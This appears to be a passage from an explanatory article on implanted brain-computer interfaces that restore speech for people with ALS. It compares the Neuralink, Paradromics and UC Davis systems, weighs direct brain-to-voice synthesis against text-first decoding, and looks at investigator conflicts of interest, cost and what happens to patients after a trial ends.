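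Both companies' announcements are easy to misread about approval. Paradromics announced "FDA approval" for its clinical study, meaning that the FDA had allowed it to test the device in people. At the end of the same announcement, the company states that the device is not for sale in any country. Neuralink states in a disclaimer, quoted in BASENOR's *Neuralink's ALS Patient Kenneth Can Think to Speak Again*, that its devices are investigational and not FDA approved. BASENOR also mentions a Breakthrough Device Designation, which only speeds up the FDA's review.

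Paradromics also called itself the first company with FDA permission to test a fully implantable device for restoring speech. That claim is hard to reconcile with the registered start date of Neuralink's VOICE trial, 3 October 2025, which was more than a month before Paradromics's announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported in September that Neuralink planned to start in October. The companies may define "fully implantable" or "speech restoration" differently.

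Other devices are further behind. The UCSF group's avatar system still uses wires, though NIH reports that the team will soon test a wireless version. The company Precision Neuroscience has tested its device during routine brain operations. Levinson (2026) writes in *ALS Nexus 2026* that computers could use its recordings to predict movement and speech. Such tests can show that a device records useful signals, but patients do not take it home.

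### A system to take outside

A wireless implant alone would not let Harrell take his system out of the house. Like his implant, Connexus sends its data to a computer outside the body, and that computer still has to run the decoder and the language models.

Shrinking Harrell's cart of equipment is mostly a computing problem, and a design that needs less memory, such as the one from Zhang and colleagues, would help. Another option is to send the data over the internet to a more powerful computer, but users would be unable to speak through the system whenever the connection failed, and data from their private conversations would leave the house.

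Котов (2026) reports in *Люди с параличом испытали нейроинтерфейсы для общения голосом и текстом* that researchers from Georgia Tech and Emory University presented a portable system that turns brain signals into text at the Neuroscience 2026 conference in November. At the same meeting, another group described a person who had communicated independently for more than a year using signals linked to intended movement. Harrell and the Dutch woman also have long records of independent use. The report does not make clear how fast the person could communicate. All the systems remain experimental.

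Harrell could benefit from a smaller computer before he gets a wireless implant, which would require another operation. His pedestals could connect to equipment mounted on his wheelchair, for example, so he could speak at a restaurant or in a doctor's office.

### A voice without text

Harrell's everyday system works out the words before it speaks them. A direct brain-to-voice system skips that step and estimates, moment by moment, the sound the person is trying to make, which a synthesiser plays straight away.

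Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at UC Davis built such a system with Harrell and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Training it was difficult because the decoder needed examples of the sounds he intended, and he could no longer produce them. The researchers therefore took sentences he had tried to read aloud from a screen, generated audio of each one in a copy of his former voice, and matched its timing to his brain activity. The decoder then learnt to predict the features of that audio from the signals his electrodes recorded.

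The sound came out after 25 milliseconds, according to UC Davis, which is about as long as it takes people to hear their own voice when they speak. Other accounts of the 2025 work give the delay as 10 milliseconds, possibly because they leave out part of the path from the electrodes to the loudspeaker. The text-first system takes a median of 1.8 seconds to finish a sentence after he stops.

A direct voice also conveys things that text leaves out. Harrell could make interjections, say words the system had never encountered, stress a particular word and sing short, simple melodies. He could also raise his pitch to ask a question, whereas with the text-first system, whether "you're going home" sounds like a question depends on how the text-to-speech program reads it. The direct voice also let him speak quickly enough to interrupt someone.

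The direct voice was harder to understand than the text-first system. Particle.news' *UC Davis Neural Interface Delivers Expressive Speech in 10 Milliseconds* reports that listeners understood about 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without the device. The text-first system was already getting 97.5% of words right in 2024. Its language model can correct a badly decoded phoneme using the rest of the sentence, but a direct voice has to play each sound before the following sounds are decoded and can't correct it afterward.

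The 60% also comes from the harder of two listening tests, in which people wrote down what they heard. In the other, they listened to a sentence and picked its transcript from six options. They were right about 94% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, so the voice clearly carried a lot of information. But recognising a sentence from a short list is much easier than understanding it in conversation.

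That score makes a newer figure hard to interpret. The UC Davis team presented further results at the Neuroscience conference in November 2026, which The Straits Times covered in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). An AI-generated summary printed with the article gives the intelligibility of the words as 94% and attributes the improvement to a reanalysis. If listeners reached 94% by writing down what they heard, without options to choose from, the voice has become much clearer since 2025. But the old matching score was also 94%, so the summary may report the wrong test. Until the team publishes its method, the 94% should not replace the 60%.

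On either reading, the 94% comes from applying new methods to stored recordings, not from a live conversation. Researchers can try many versions of a method on the same recordings and keep the best one. In live use, the speaker hears the voice and may change what he does in response. He might learn to make the sounds clearer, or he might hesitate when he hears a mistake.

The Straits Times describes the speaker as a 46-year-old man with ALS. Harrell was 45 when he enrolled in 2023, so the recordings may be his, from a couple of years ago.

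The presentation also included T21, a 58-year-old trained singer whose voice ALS had gradually silenced. She used the system to sing a musical scale, and she cried with joy. Her result suggests that the pitch signals the team had found in Harrell are not unique to him. A scale tests only pitch, not whether a listener could understand her speech. Her years of training may also give her more precise control over her voice than other patients would have.

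Researchers asked to comment wanted to see the method tested in real time and in fully implantable devices, according to the same summary. For now, text first is much better for someone who needs a doctor or an employer to understand them, though someone joking with family might prefer the faster, less accurate voice. The same brain recordings could in principle drive both, so future users may not have to choose one permanently.

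### Researchers and companies

The people who run the academic trials increasingly run the commercial ones too. Brandman, one of the two leaders of Harrell's study, is also the lead investigator of Connect-One, which Paradromics sponsors. Daniel Rubin, who leads Connect-One's work at Mass General Brigham, was the first author of the BrainGate safety analysis.

This overlap is reasonable because very few surgeons and neurologists have experience with these implants, and a first trial in people is safer when experienced doctors run it. But it also means these researchers' comments are not independent. For example, Brandman called the Michigan woman's speech "a landmark milestone for the field" in the sponsor's press release about a trial he leads.

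The overlap could also affect Harrell's study, because a company planning to sell speech implants benefits when an academic study shows that people can use one every day. This makes independent replication more valuable, especially for results that depend on judgement, such as the ratings of everyday sentences. The usage data come from software logs, so the overlap gives no reason to doubt them.

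The companies also have ambitions beyond treating paralysis. Neuralink hopes to put a device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, expects users to control AI models through its implant. Patients with ALS might benefit from the money that such plans attract, but a company pursuing a larger market could also lose interest in a small group who need a lot of support.

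### Cost and support after a trial

None of these speech implants is for sale, so none has a price. Besides the device, the cost would have to include surgery, training for the household, replacement equipment and technical support like Harrell had throughout the study. A hospital or company would have to provide that support to every patient, and insurers would have to decide whether to pay for it.

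Trial volunteers cannot count on a lasting benefit. Chang Lab's *Speech Neuroprosthesis*, the UCSF group's recruitment page, states that the study is not intended to help participants directly. That is standard for an early trial, but it is hard to reconcile with a device that becomes someone's main way of speaking. If Harrell lost access to his device, he would have to go back to his interpreter and head mouse.

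Researchers in the Paradromics trial will follow the Michigan woman for six years. Fromson does not describe a plan for her implant after that, or for what happens if the company closes first. The Dutch woman used hers for about seven years, so a successful implant can outlast a planned study. A plan matters more for a fully implanted device, because a family cannot repair a transmitter inside the chest, and removing it takes another operation.
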